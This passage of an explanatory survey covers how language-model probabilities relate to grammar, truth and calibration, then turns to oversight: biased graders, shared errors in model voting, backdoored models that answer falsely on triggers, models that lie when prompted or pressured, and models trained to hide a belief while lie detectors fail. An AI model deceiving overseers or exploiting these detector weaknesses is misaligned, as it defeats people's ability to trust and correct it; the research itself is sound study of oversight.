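When Hu and colleagues pooled the English sentences instead of comparing them in pairs, none of the five scores they used gave an AUROC above 0.75 for GPT-2 or Llama-3-70B. On standard matched pairs, the models gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. AUROC is also a share of pairs, so the two figures are on the same scale. The difference between them is smaller than one might expect from the theory. One reason is that the best pooled results came from scores that average over tokens, in one case after adjusting for word frequency. These steps remove some of the differences between messages.

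Other linguists, including Evelina Leivada and colleagues, have argued that if probability reflected grammatical knowledge, some threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The account above explains why the two groups' probabilities overlap without assuming that the model lacks grammatical knowledge. It also means that we can't tell from a single sentence's probability whether a low value comes from an error or an unusual message.

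The same design works less well for truth. Shi and colleagues found that models separated true from false statements about capitals very well when the wording was fixed. But a false statement expresses a different message from the true one, so the message no longer cancels out in the comparison, and a popular misconception can still be more probable than the truth.

### Grouping replies by meaning

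A matched pair requires a specific alternative to compare with. For open-ended questions, researchers can instead sample many replies and group those that give the same answer. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which builds on work by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 and became popular through a paper by Farquhar and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, compute it as follows:

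1. Sample several replies to the question and put the first one in a group of its own.
2. Compare each later reply with the first member of each existing group. A judge, such as another language model, decides whether the two mean the same.
3. Add the reply to the first group that matches, or start a new group if none does.
4. Estimate the probability P of each answer as its group's share of the replies.
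5. Compute the entropy of these shares, −Σ P ln P.

The procedure compares replies only with the first member of a group because the judge can be inconsistent. It may label A and B as a match, and B and C as a match, but not A and C.

Suppose six of ten replies about Australia's capital say Canberra in various ways, three say Sydney and one says Melbourne. The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, and it would be the same if all six Canberra replies had identical wording. It would be 0 if all ten replies gave the same answer and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if each gave a different one.

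Low semantic entropy shows that the model answers consistently, but a model can be consistently wrong. Semantic entropy is also not a probability of being right. Yu and colleagues turn it into a confidence score by taking the exponential of its negative. In the example, this score is 0.41, although Canberra's share is 0.60. The score can never exceed the share of the most common answer and is usually lower, so it would make a model look underconfident even if its shares matched its accuracy exactly.

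### Why learning to predict text can calibrate answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use the share of the most common answer as the model's semantic confidence. They call a model semantically calibrated if, across questions, these shares match how often the most common answers are right.

Base models may acquire this property from learning to predict tokens, because miscalibration would leave them with an easy way to lower their prediction loss. This is the argument behind δ in the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, applied to answers. Suppose that on some set of questions, the model's top answer has a share of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by 0.64 and rescaling would bring the share down to 60% and lower the loss by 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues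 prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss.

Training can find such an adjustment only if the model can make it one token at a time. To scale all wordings of the top answer by a factor s, the model must multiply the probability of each possible next token by 1 + (s − 1)g, where g is the chance that a reply continuing with that token will give the top answer, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the question asks for the capital of France and the top answer is Paris. If the reply begins with "Paris", g is close to 1, and if it begins with "Rome", g is close to 0. If it begins with "It's", the answer is still open, so g is in between.

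The model must be able to predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to give its top answer. It doesn't need to predict whether that answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment is simple to compute from the values of g. They assume, with only partial theoretical support, that training on text finds the improvements that are easy to learn.

The theory leads to three predictions. Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning and training on human preferences can break this calibration, because these methods don't minimise prediction loss. Written-out reasoning can break it too, because a model usually can't predict the answer to a hard mathematics problem before working through it.

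### Calibration before and after post-training

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. Each prompt contained five examples with correct answers, and the models gave 50 replies per question. Replies took the form of a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, written-out reasoning. The researchers measured calibration error as a smoothed average of the gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

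Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and those with a billion parameters or fewer did about as well as the largest. The models were also well calibrated when they answered in full sentences, which the examples encouraged them to phrase in different ways. Calibration therefore didn't depend on each answer having only one likely wording. The table shows calibration errors on competition-level mathematics problems for two sizes of Qwen3.

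| Reply | 8B, base | 8B, post-trained | 14B, base | 14B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.017 | 0.947 | 0.030 | 0.951 |
| Full sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 | 0.024 | 0.504 |
| Written-out reasoning | 0.203 | 0.126 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

The errors near 0.95 are probably not typical of post-training. A model can score that badly only if it repeats nearly the same answer every time and is almost always wrong. The reply format may have contributed. Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a short answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues discarded those replies. Still, many other post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

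The type of post-training affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with two models that other developers had derived from it. One was trained to imitate example replies, using the same prediction loss as base training. The other was trained this way and then given preference training, which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. The preference-trained model was much worse calibrated than the other two.

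The base models were underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up well under 100% of the replies. Majority voting works well here because the right answer only has to be the most common one. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems.

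Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether models are calibrated when they can predict their own answers. They trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the original model's answers without any reasoning. Across five model sizes and three reply styles, calibration was good where the add-on predicted these answers well. It was poor for written-out reasoning and for full sentences from the smallest model, where prediction was difficult. These results support the proposed mechanism, although all 15 come from one model family and one dataset. The check doesn't require an answer key, so developers could also use it on questions whose answers nobody knows.

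These findings are compatible with Wagner and Abend's argument that answer probabilities shouldn't match accuracy, because that argument concerns models meant to give the best answer every time. A base model prompted with five correct answers instead has to predict how a list of correct answers continues, and good predictions have to reflect how often each candidate is right.

The theory also assumes that the questions and reference answers resemble those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Semantic confidence is therefore least trustworthy on questions that many people get wrong in the same way.

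### Poor calibration, useful ranking

These calibration errors are compatible with Zenn and Geiping's finding that, across questions, the answers post-trained models gave higher probability were more often right. That finding is about how answers rank, and ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose a model answers 50 harder questions with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% right, and answers 50 easier ones with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90% right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.70. If post-training raises the two confidence levels to 0.95 and 0.99 without changing any answers, the average calibration error rises from 0 to 0.22. The AUROC stays at 0.70 because the model is still more confident on the easier questions. In 2025, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh reported that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions were miscalibrated but still predicted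 correctness.

Post-training can also change the order. Yu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, rewarding only correct answers. They measured confidence by semantic entropy. For the Llama model, accuracy on new HotpotQA questions rose from 19% to 31%, calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.26, and AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.81. On Natural Questions, which it hadn't trained on, calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.17 and AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70. Averaged over four datasets, both measures changed by at most 0.02 for each model. The starting models had apparently already had instruction training, so these figures don't capture the full effect of post-training.

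A reward for correctness gives all wrong replies the same score, whether or not they agree with each other. A model can therefore learn to repeat one wrong answer, which then looks as confident as a right one. Yu and colleagues added a reward for agreement among right replies and disagreement among wrong ones. Compared with the starting Llama model, average AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83 and calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.11. However, accuracy on HotpotQA was 27%, compared with 31% using the correctness reward alone. The method also needs an answer key during training.

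### One claim under two conditions

Semantic entropy measures how consistently a model answers a question, so it doesn't directly score a claim someone else has written. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, score a claim by keeping its wording fixed and changing what comes before it. They compare its probability after "The following statement is factually true:" with its probability after "The following statement is factually false:".

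The comparison follows from Bayes' rule. Let p₁ be the probability of a particular claim among true claims, p₀ its probability among false claims, and π the share of all claims that are true. Then

P(true | claim) = π·p₁ / (π·p₁ + (1 − π)·p₀)

Dividing the top and bottom by π·p₁ gives

P(true | claim) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = ln(p₁/p₀) + ln(π/(1 − π))

Nobody knows p₁ and p₀, so Srey and colleagues substitute the model's probabilities for the claim under the two conditions. Suppose a claim has a log-probability of −14.0 after the "true" prefix and −16.2 after the "false" one. The difference is 2.2, and if true and false claims are equally common, the estimated probability of truth is 0.90. If the claim contained a rare name that lowered both log-probabilities by 5, neither the difference nor the estimate would change.

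The same cancellation applies to any error that affects both conditions equally. Let e₁ and e₀ be the errors in the model's two log-probabilities. Their difference equals the true value of ln(p₁/p₀) plus e₁ − e₀. If both errors have the same mean, the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, then e₁ − e₀ has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The formula that converts z to a probability has a slope of at most 1/4, so if π is also correct, the calibration error is at most

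σ√(2(1 − ρ)) / 4

When σ is 2, this limit is 0.71 if the errors are uncorrelated, 0.22 if their correlation is 0.9, and 0.07 if it is 0.99. Srey and colleagues consider a strong correlation plausible because the same model scores the same words twice, but they leave it as an empirical question.

Good calibration alone would not make the score useful, since a model that ignored the prefix would give every claim a probability of 0.5.

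Srey and colleagues tested base and instruction-trained versions of 12 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used about 6,000 short statements on topics such as cities, chemical elements and inventions, each in eight languages. They divided the difference in log-probability by the number of tokens and averaged it over five phrasings of the two prefixes. The table compares the AUROC of this score with that of negative log-likelihood (the negative logarithm of the sequence probability) and of two scores based on asking the model whether the statement is true.

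| Score | English | Hindi | Thai | Mean of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" and "false" conditions compared | 0.778 | 0.581 | 0.601 | 0.689 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.725 | 0.550 | 0.560 | 0.644 |
| True-or-false question, normalised | 0.744 | 0.640 | 0.628 | 0.694 |
| True-or-false question, not normalised | 0.618 | 0.543 | 0.558 | 0.591 |

The comparison was the best score in English but slightly worse than the normalised question on average. The question did better in Hindi, Thai, Italian and Portuguese, though the last two differences were negligible. In English, plain negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.725, which is high for a score that does not correct for wording. These statements are short and follow similar patterns within each topic, so their wording probably varies much less than it would in ordinary text.

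Almost all the benefit came from comparing the two conditions. Averaged over all languages, the log-probability had an AUROC of 0.63 after the "true" prefix and 0.60 after the "false" prefix, so true claims tended to be more probable than false ones even when the prefix introduced them as false. The prefix changed the probabilities only a little, but subtracting one log-probability from the other isolated that change and raised the AUROC to 0.69.

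The comparison also had the lowest average calibration error, at 0.115, but this is weak evidence in its favour. A score called maximum sequence probability had a lower error in six of the eight languages, despite an average AUROC of only 0.57. The comparison had the lowest average because its errors in Hindi and Thai were very low, at about 0.06, yet in those languages it could barely distinguish true claims from false ones. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), was about 0.25 in both languages, the same as a constant estimate of 0.5 would get.

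Dividing by length helps explain why the estimates stay so close to 0.5. If the claim in the earlier example had eight tokens, its difference of 2.2 would become 0.28, and the estimated probability of truth would fall from 0.90 to 0.57. The division hardly affected AUROC here, but the estimate is no longer the probability that Bayes' rule gives.

The estimate also depends on knowing what share of the claims are true. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90% but kept assuming an even split, the calibration error rose to as much as 0.4. Using the correct share brought it down to as little as 0.04. The AUROC stayed the same, since the correction adds the same constant to every claim's z.

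To improve the weak results in Hindi, Srey and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-4B to reproduce, for each Hindi statement, the difference in log-probability that it gave the English translation. This training required no truth labels. AUROC on new Hindi statements rose from 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 in English. AUROC did not improve when they trained the model to match the two English log-probabilities separately. Matching them separately also makes the model copy how probable the English wording is, which has nothing to do with truth. According to a language-model judge, the share of correct claims in the model's Hindi biographies rose from 27% to 33% after the first kind of training, and almost as much after the second.

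### Asking the model whether a claim is true

A more direct method is to show a model a claim and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues proposed this method, whose score is called P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In the version Srey and colleagues tested, the prompt gives the claim and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the probability of the "True" answer. The claim's wording matters less here because the model reads the claim but doesn't have to predict it.

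The wording of the verdict can still matter. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.2, "False" 0.1 and other continuations 0.7, P(True) is 0.2, even though "True" is twice as likely as "False". Dividing by the combined probability of both verdicts gives a normalised P(True) of 0.67. Normalising raised the AUROC in English from 0.618 to 0.744. Holtzman and colleagues had described the same problem, in which strings outside the list of options take probability from those on it.

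Asking the model also requires it to respond in the expected way, which depends on its training and the prompt format. The table gives AUROC averaged over the eight languages.

| Model and prompt format | Two conditions compared | True-or-false question, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 0.736 | 0.782 |
| Base, chat format | 0.682 | 0.650 |
| Instruction-trained, plain text | 0.678 | 0.751 |
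| Instruction-trained, chat format | 0.652 | 0.550 |

In plain text, asking the question worked clearly better than comparing conditions. With instruction-trained models in chat format, which is how most people use them, asking the question was close to useless. The overall averages in the earlier table combine these chat results with the two plain-text settings, so the two methods looked about equally good. The study only tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may answer such questions more reliably.

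Both methods did worse with instruction-trained models than with base models, whereas Zenn and Geiping found that post-training improved the link between probability and correctness across questions. Zenn and Geiping scored answers the models had generated, while Srey and colleagues scored statements from a dataset. Instruction training prepares a model to write replies, so its probabilities for isolated statements may become less informative even as its own answers become easier to rank.

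A model that does poorly on a direct question may still have the relevant information. Hu and colleagues argue that asking models whether a sentence is grammatical systematically underestimates what they have learned about grammar. A model trained on text without the word "grammatical" might follow every rule and still fail to answer.

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence as a number. Yu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained this way often stated different confidence levels in replies that gave the same answer. For three model families, they compared two such training methods with the same models' semantic entropy before this training. One method gave average AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.70, below the 0.74 to 0.79 from semantic entropy. The other reached 0.76 to 0.80 and beat semantic entropy for two of the three families. Stated confidence needs only one reply per question,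 while semantic entropy needs several.

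## Tests close to oversight: graders, confident falsehoods and deliberate lies

When nobody can check a model's answers directly, overseers rely on human ratings, verdicts from other models, or agreement among several models. These checks can catch errors that the model's own probabilities miss, but only if they don't favour the same wrong answers. However, both people and models tend to prefer predictable text, and different models often make the same mistakes. Lying adds a further problem, because a lying model's probabilities describe what it will say rather than what it believes.

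### Human raters and familiar text

If human raters like a reply because it sounds familiar, training on their ratings makes familiar text more probable whether or not it is correct. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same prompt and having the same correctness rating. They then computed each reply's log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

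The study models the reward that a reply earns from raters, leaving aside random noise, as

r = r_true + α · ln p

where r_true is the reply's real usefulness and p is its probability under the base model. If α is zero, familiarity makes no difference. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a margin of 0.07. In the standard model of preference data, one reply beats another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. If two equally useful replies differ by 0.5 in log-probability per token, an α of 0.57 gives the more predictable one a 57% chance of winning.

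The matching depends on how accurate the correctness ratings are. *Verbalized Sampling* cites psychological research showing that people tend to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to process. Raters may therefore have given a familiar-sounding error the same correctness rating as a true reply. The two replies in a pair could also differ in clarity. A clearer reply might be both more helpful and more predictable, so α probably includes some preference for good writing.

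In theory, training on such ratings sharpens a model. If β is the drift penalty from the opening section, the ideal model gives each reply a probability proportional to p^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true/β). Among equally useful replies, this is a power distribution with exponent 1 + α/β. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.5, the exponent is 2.1, so training would roughly square the probabilities. However, α was estimated from per-token averages, and the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for a 200-token reply is only 1 + 0.57/(0.5 × 200), or about 1.006. So although the ratings are evidence of the bias, it may sharpen the distribution over long replies very little.

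### Model judges

Language models that grade replies may have the same bias. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight model judges with people, using 33,000 conversations in which people had chosen between two models' replies. GPT-4's verdicts matched the human choice 94.5% of the time when people preferred GPT-4's own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

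To find out why judges favour their own writing, Wataoka and colleagues computed the perplexity of the replies under six open judges. Most of these judges favoured replies with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For those four, the preference was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the replies. The researchers conclude that judges favour their own writing because it is predictable to them. They couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. Later tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges also showed a stronger preference for low perplexity than people had.

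Low-perplexity replies may also differ from others in length or style, so the comparison doesn't isolate predictability. Weak judging can also look like self-preference. According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a judge that can't answer a question may vote for its own reply for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. When the study compared these votes with the judge's votes for other models' replies, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, although those examples made up 89.6% of the total self-preference.

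If post-training narrows what a model writes, it might also train the model to favor narrow writing by other models. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models. The model from each training stage wrote short stories and judged the other family's. Stories from the post-trained models were less surprising per token than those from the base models, by 7–9% for OLMo-2 and 24–25% for Zephyr, when scored by the other family's base model.

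The model at each stage judged 200 pairs of stories, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each story being "better", after adjusting for length. From the base model to any later stage, the estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point. The data don't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

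This is compatible with the finding that judges overrate low-perplexity text, because that bias may exist before post-training. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories. The experiment also used only ten prompts and no factual questions, so it provides little evidence about how larger judges treat a familiar-sounding error.

A preference for predictable text isn't always a mistake. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get less predictable stories of equal quality from the final Zephyr model. Asking for a story with a probability under 10% did not measurably change predictability. Sampling at a higher temperature lowered it, but also produced stories that contradicted themselves. In blind comparisons of eight pairs, including some of ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story six times.

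The wording of the question affected the judges much more than predictability did. One Zephyr stage chose a scrambled copy over the original story 87% of the time when asked which text was "more creative", but chose the original 88% of the time when asked which was "better".

### Confident falsehoods

Models can also give false answers with high token probabilities even when they can answer the same kind of question correctly. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) measured this in models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Other researchers had trained these models to answer yes-or-no questions falsely if the prompt contained a woman's first name, an informal greeting or a morning time. The study tested six combinations of model and trigger, based on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Without the trigger, each model answered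 at least 94.5% of the questions correctly. With it, the models together gave 877 false answers that the study could analyse.

The study's measure of confidence is the average probability of the tokens in a response.

| Model and trigger | Correct answers without the trigger | False answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, name | 0.910 | 0.823 |
| Gemma, time | 0.908 | 0.781 |
| Llama, greeting | 0.878 | 0.804 |
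| Llama, time | 0.858 | 0.789 |
| Qwen, name | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Qwen, greeting | 0.864 | 0.833 |

In five of the six cases, false answers had lower probabilities than correct ones, and the AUROC for telling them apart was between 0.70 and 0.98. For Qwen with the name trigger, the AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than chance. That model was right 97% of the time without a name in the prompt and 6% of the time with one, but its token probabilities did not reflect this drop.

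Asking the Qwen model to rate its own answers didn't help, because it rated the false ones as 87% likely to be true on average. The models' written reasoning also usually treated the false answer as correct. When a separate model checked the responses for signs of deception, it flagged only 11–25% of the false answers in the six cases. These falsehoods therefore resemble sincere mistakes more than lies, even though the researchers deliberately built them into the models.

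The averages cover the whole response, including the reasoning and the stated confidence, so they don't isolate the probability of the false "yes" or "no". A backdoor is also an artificial cause of error, so the result shows that a model can be confidently wrong about something it gets right elsewhere, but not how often ordinary training causes this.

### Common misconceptions

In 2021, Stephanie Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. It tests for widely repeated errors, to which a model may assign a higher probability than to the truth. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, which makes sense if they were better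 at reproducing what people write.

These results don't show how common such errors are, because Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to provoke false answers and removed most of the questions in their first batch that GPT-3 got right. The questions and reference answers have also been public since 2021, so current models may have learned them from their training data, which makes their scores on the test hard to interpret.

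Newer models still share misconceptions on less familiar subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombia's legal system. The best model got 90.5% right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that only one or two models miss can inflate this figure, but the benchmark's majority-voting results also suggest shared errors.

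### Why polling models often fails

Majority voting improves accuracy if the voters are usually right and make independent mistakes. If five models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority is still right only 70% of the time, and all five models agree on the wrong answers.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested polling on questions for which the models had no way to check their answers. Each question had two possible answers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge, supplied 35 questions, and BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions), Com2Sense (common sense) and Predict-the-Future (forecasts) supplied 100 each. Five open models answered each question 25 times at each of two temperatures, with further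 samples for stated confidence and for predictions of how other models would vote. The table gives percentage accuracy at a temperature of 1.

| Model | HLE, single answer | HLE, majority | BoolQ, single answer | BoolQ, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3 | 28.7 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1 | 11.7 | 74.0 | 79.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7 | 8.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 | 25.1 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
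| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 | 20.2 | 69.9 | 69.9 |

A majority vote over one model's samples selects the answer with the highest semantic confidence, so the table also tests whether a model's most probable answer is right. On the HLE questions, that answer was wrong roughly 71–91% of the time, whereas a coin toss would be wrong about half the time. This is partly because the makers of HLE rejected questions that leading models could already answer. In practice, an overseer facing such a question has no way to know that the vote should be reversed.

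The evidence that voting doesn't help is weaker for BoolQ. Majority voting raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average, and with 100 questions the 95% interval around each model's result extends 8 to 10 points either way, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit. It does show that drawing more samples from a model adds little variety, because raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 changed the most common answer in at most 6.6% of cases for any model.

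Weighting the votes by stated confidence didn't consistently improve results either, because confidence tracked agreement with other models almost as closely as it tracked correctness. The models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at identifying the right answer.

A more sophisticated rule chooses the answer that is more popular than the voters predicted. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, while the average prediction is that 92% will. "No" gets 20% of the vote instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly selects it. The rule works if the minority who know the answer also know that most others will get it wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report large gains from this rule on HLE but lower accuracy on BoolQ. Even on HLE, it did not consistently beat majority voting when a single model supplied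 all the votes.

Other tests of such rules have had mixed results. Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, had four models vote on 871 code-review items and found that every version of a related rule was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai and colleagues, 2025) reports that its methods for combining models' answers consistently beat standard baselines. A rule can therefore beat majority voting, but one that depends on how models' errors are related may fail where that relationship changes.

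Models seem to share errors partly because they have similar habits as well as similar knowledge. When the Stanford researchers gave different models random strings and asked for pseudo-random output, a task with no right answer, the models' outputs were still correlated. Shared errors also limit how well one model's sequence probability can check another's answer, because a model that has learned the same misconception will give the error a high probability too.

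The Colombian law benchmark shows the same limit with more models. A vote among all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. That comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because identifying the best model requires an answer key. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, from which *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that the models collectively know the answers. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

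*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version of the Stanford study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, suggests treating agreement among models as a warning that a question needs further checking. Agreement alone would be a poor warning, because models also agree on easy questions that they all get right. An overseer would need another sign that models tend to fail together on the question.

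### How probable is a lie?

The probability of a model's lie depends on how many lies it can choose from. Suppose a question has four options and a truthful model gives the right one a probability of 0.98. If the model has to lie and has no preference among the three wrong options, each gets about 0.33, so the lie looks less certain than the truth would have. On a yes-or-no question, the only available lie can have a probability of 0.98. A lie can be just as probable when the model's goal determines it, as when a seller has to say that a car has never been in an accident.

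Models make this kind of choice in experiments that instruct them to lie. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote in its reasoning that D was the correct answer, then listed A, B and C as possible lies. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) traces a similar process inside a Llama model using the logit lens, which converts activations from intermediate layers into token probabilities. The model was told to give a one-word lie in response to a question whose correct answer is Canberra.

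A few tokens before the reply began, the late layers predicted "Canberra" with low entropy (about 2). Two tokens later, the entropy had risen to about 6, with probability spread over "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth". At the last position before the reply, the model predicted "Melbourne". This is a single example, but it shows how a model can represent the truth internally and still give a lie higher probability in its output.

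Lying had no consistent effect on token probability measured over whole responses. Asad and colleagues gave three open models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each, and sometimes instructed them to answer incorrectly. The instruction lowered the average token probability for GPT-OSS and GLM but raised it for Qwen. Low token probability identified deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-OSS, 0.68 for GLM and 0.53 for Qwen.

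Asking the models how likely their answers were to be true worked far better, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. These figures overstate how well the method detects lies, because nearly all the deceptive responses came from prompts that asked for a falsehood. A score could do well by reflecting that instruction alone.

### Lies that nobody asked for

A more realistic test uses models that deceive without being told to lie. Asad and colleagues used two sets of scenarios that pressure a model to mislead, the MASK benchmark described in the opening section and the similar DeceptionBench. GPT-5-Nano labelled each response as deceptive or not by comparing the response and its reasoning with the reference answer. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators. The table shows AUROC for several signals on responses to prompts that didn't ask for falsehoods.

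| Signal | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stated belief that the answer is true | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Low stated readiness to defend the answer | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 |
| Low P(True), asked separately | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Low average token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

Token probability carried some information about deception, but stated belief was better in all four columns. GPT-OSS was an exception on DeceptionBench, where token probability had an AUROC of 0.754 and stated belief had 0.600. That result is uncertain because it depends on about 30 deceptive responses. The token average again covers the whole response, so it may reflect how predictable the model's reasoning was more than how probable the deceptive statement was.

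Stated belief worked because the models, when asked, often rated a misleading answer as unlikely to be true, even in a new conversation that showed only the question and the answer. In that setting, Qwen and GLM gave deceptive answers an average stated belief between 0.16 and 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the other answers.

This method depends on the model's cooperation, because a model could protect a lie by stating a high belief in it. The Qwen model with the name trigger did state high belief in its false answers, though it showed no sign of deliberate deception. A prompt asking for maximum certainty was enough to raise the models' readiness to defend an answer, while their stated belief stayed low. This matters for human oversight because, in 78% of comparisons between two deceptive responses, annotators said they would be more likely to follow the one the model was more ready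 to defend.

Reasoning length is a similarly ambiguous signal. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* counted the reasoning tokens that models wrote before answering. Models told to answer as a "bullshitter", someone indifferent to the truth, consistently wrote more than models told to be truthful, and usually about as much as models told to lie. But some of the extra reasoning was spent working out what the role required, and a difficult question can also make an honest model reason at length.

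*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) studied attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. In seven models, the heads most active when a model was told to lie tended to be most active when it agreed with a user's false claim, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.93. The same heads also took part in ordinary judgements of whether a statement was true, so their activity alone wouldn't show that a model was lying.

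### Lies learned in training

A model might also learn in training to hide something, without any prompt telling it to. Researchers study this by deliberately training models to have a hidden behaviour. A false statement from such a model isn't necessarily a lie, since training may have changed what the model treats as true or taught it to give the false answer by reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of these models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

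The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore trained 13 new versions of Qwen models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One treats the user as a woman, for example by choosing feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To check that the belief wasn't limited to the training examples, the team used new tasks that drew on it only indirectly. On these tasks, the models trained to assume a gender did so 60% of the time for one version of Qwen and 78% for the other.

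One of the tested lie detectors uses token probabilities, though not those of the lie itself. After a model makes a statement, the detector asks it 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and records how much more probable "yes" is than "no" for each. A classifier trained on honest and dishonest conversations then uses the 50 differences to classify the statement as honest or a lie. Two other detectors, called probes, apply classifiers to the model's internal activations. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Random guessing would score 0.50.

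| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the statement itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A judge model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained lies. That figure is probably too high for lies in general, because the researchers selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

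Part of the drop to 0.50 came from the detector's threshold. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell from 0.93 to 0.62, so it could still rank lies slightly better than chance. It's also unclear whether training the model to keep the secret caused the drop. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to be secretive about gender in the same way, the detector, which uses token probabilities, was again close to chance. It seems to have learned features of the lies in its training data that don't apply to hiding a secret. The probe on "did you lie?" did well on the prompted secret, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training the model does seem to have weakened that probe's signal.

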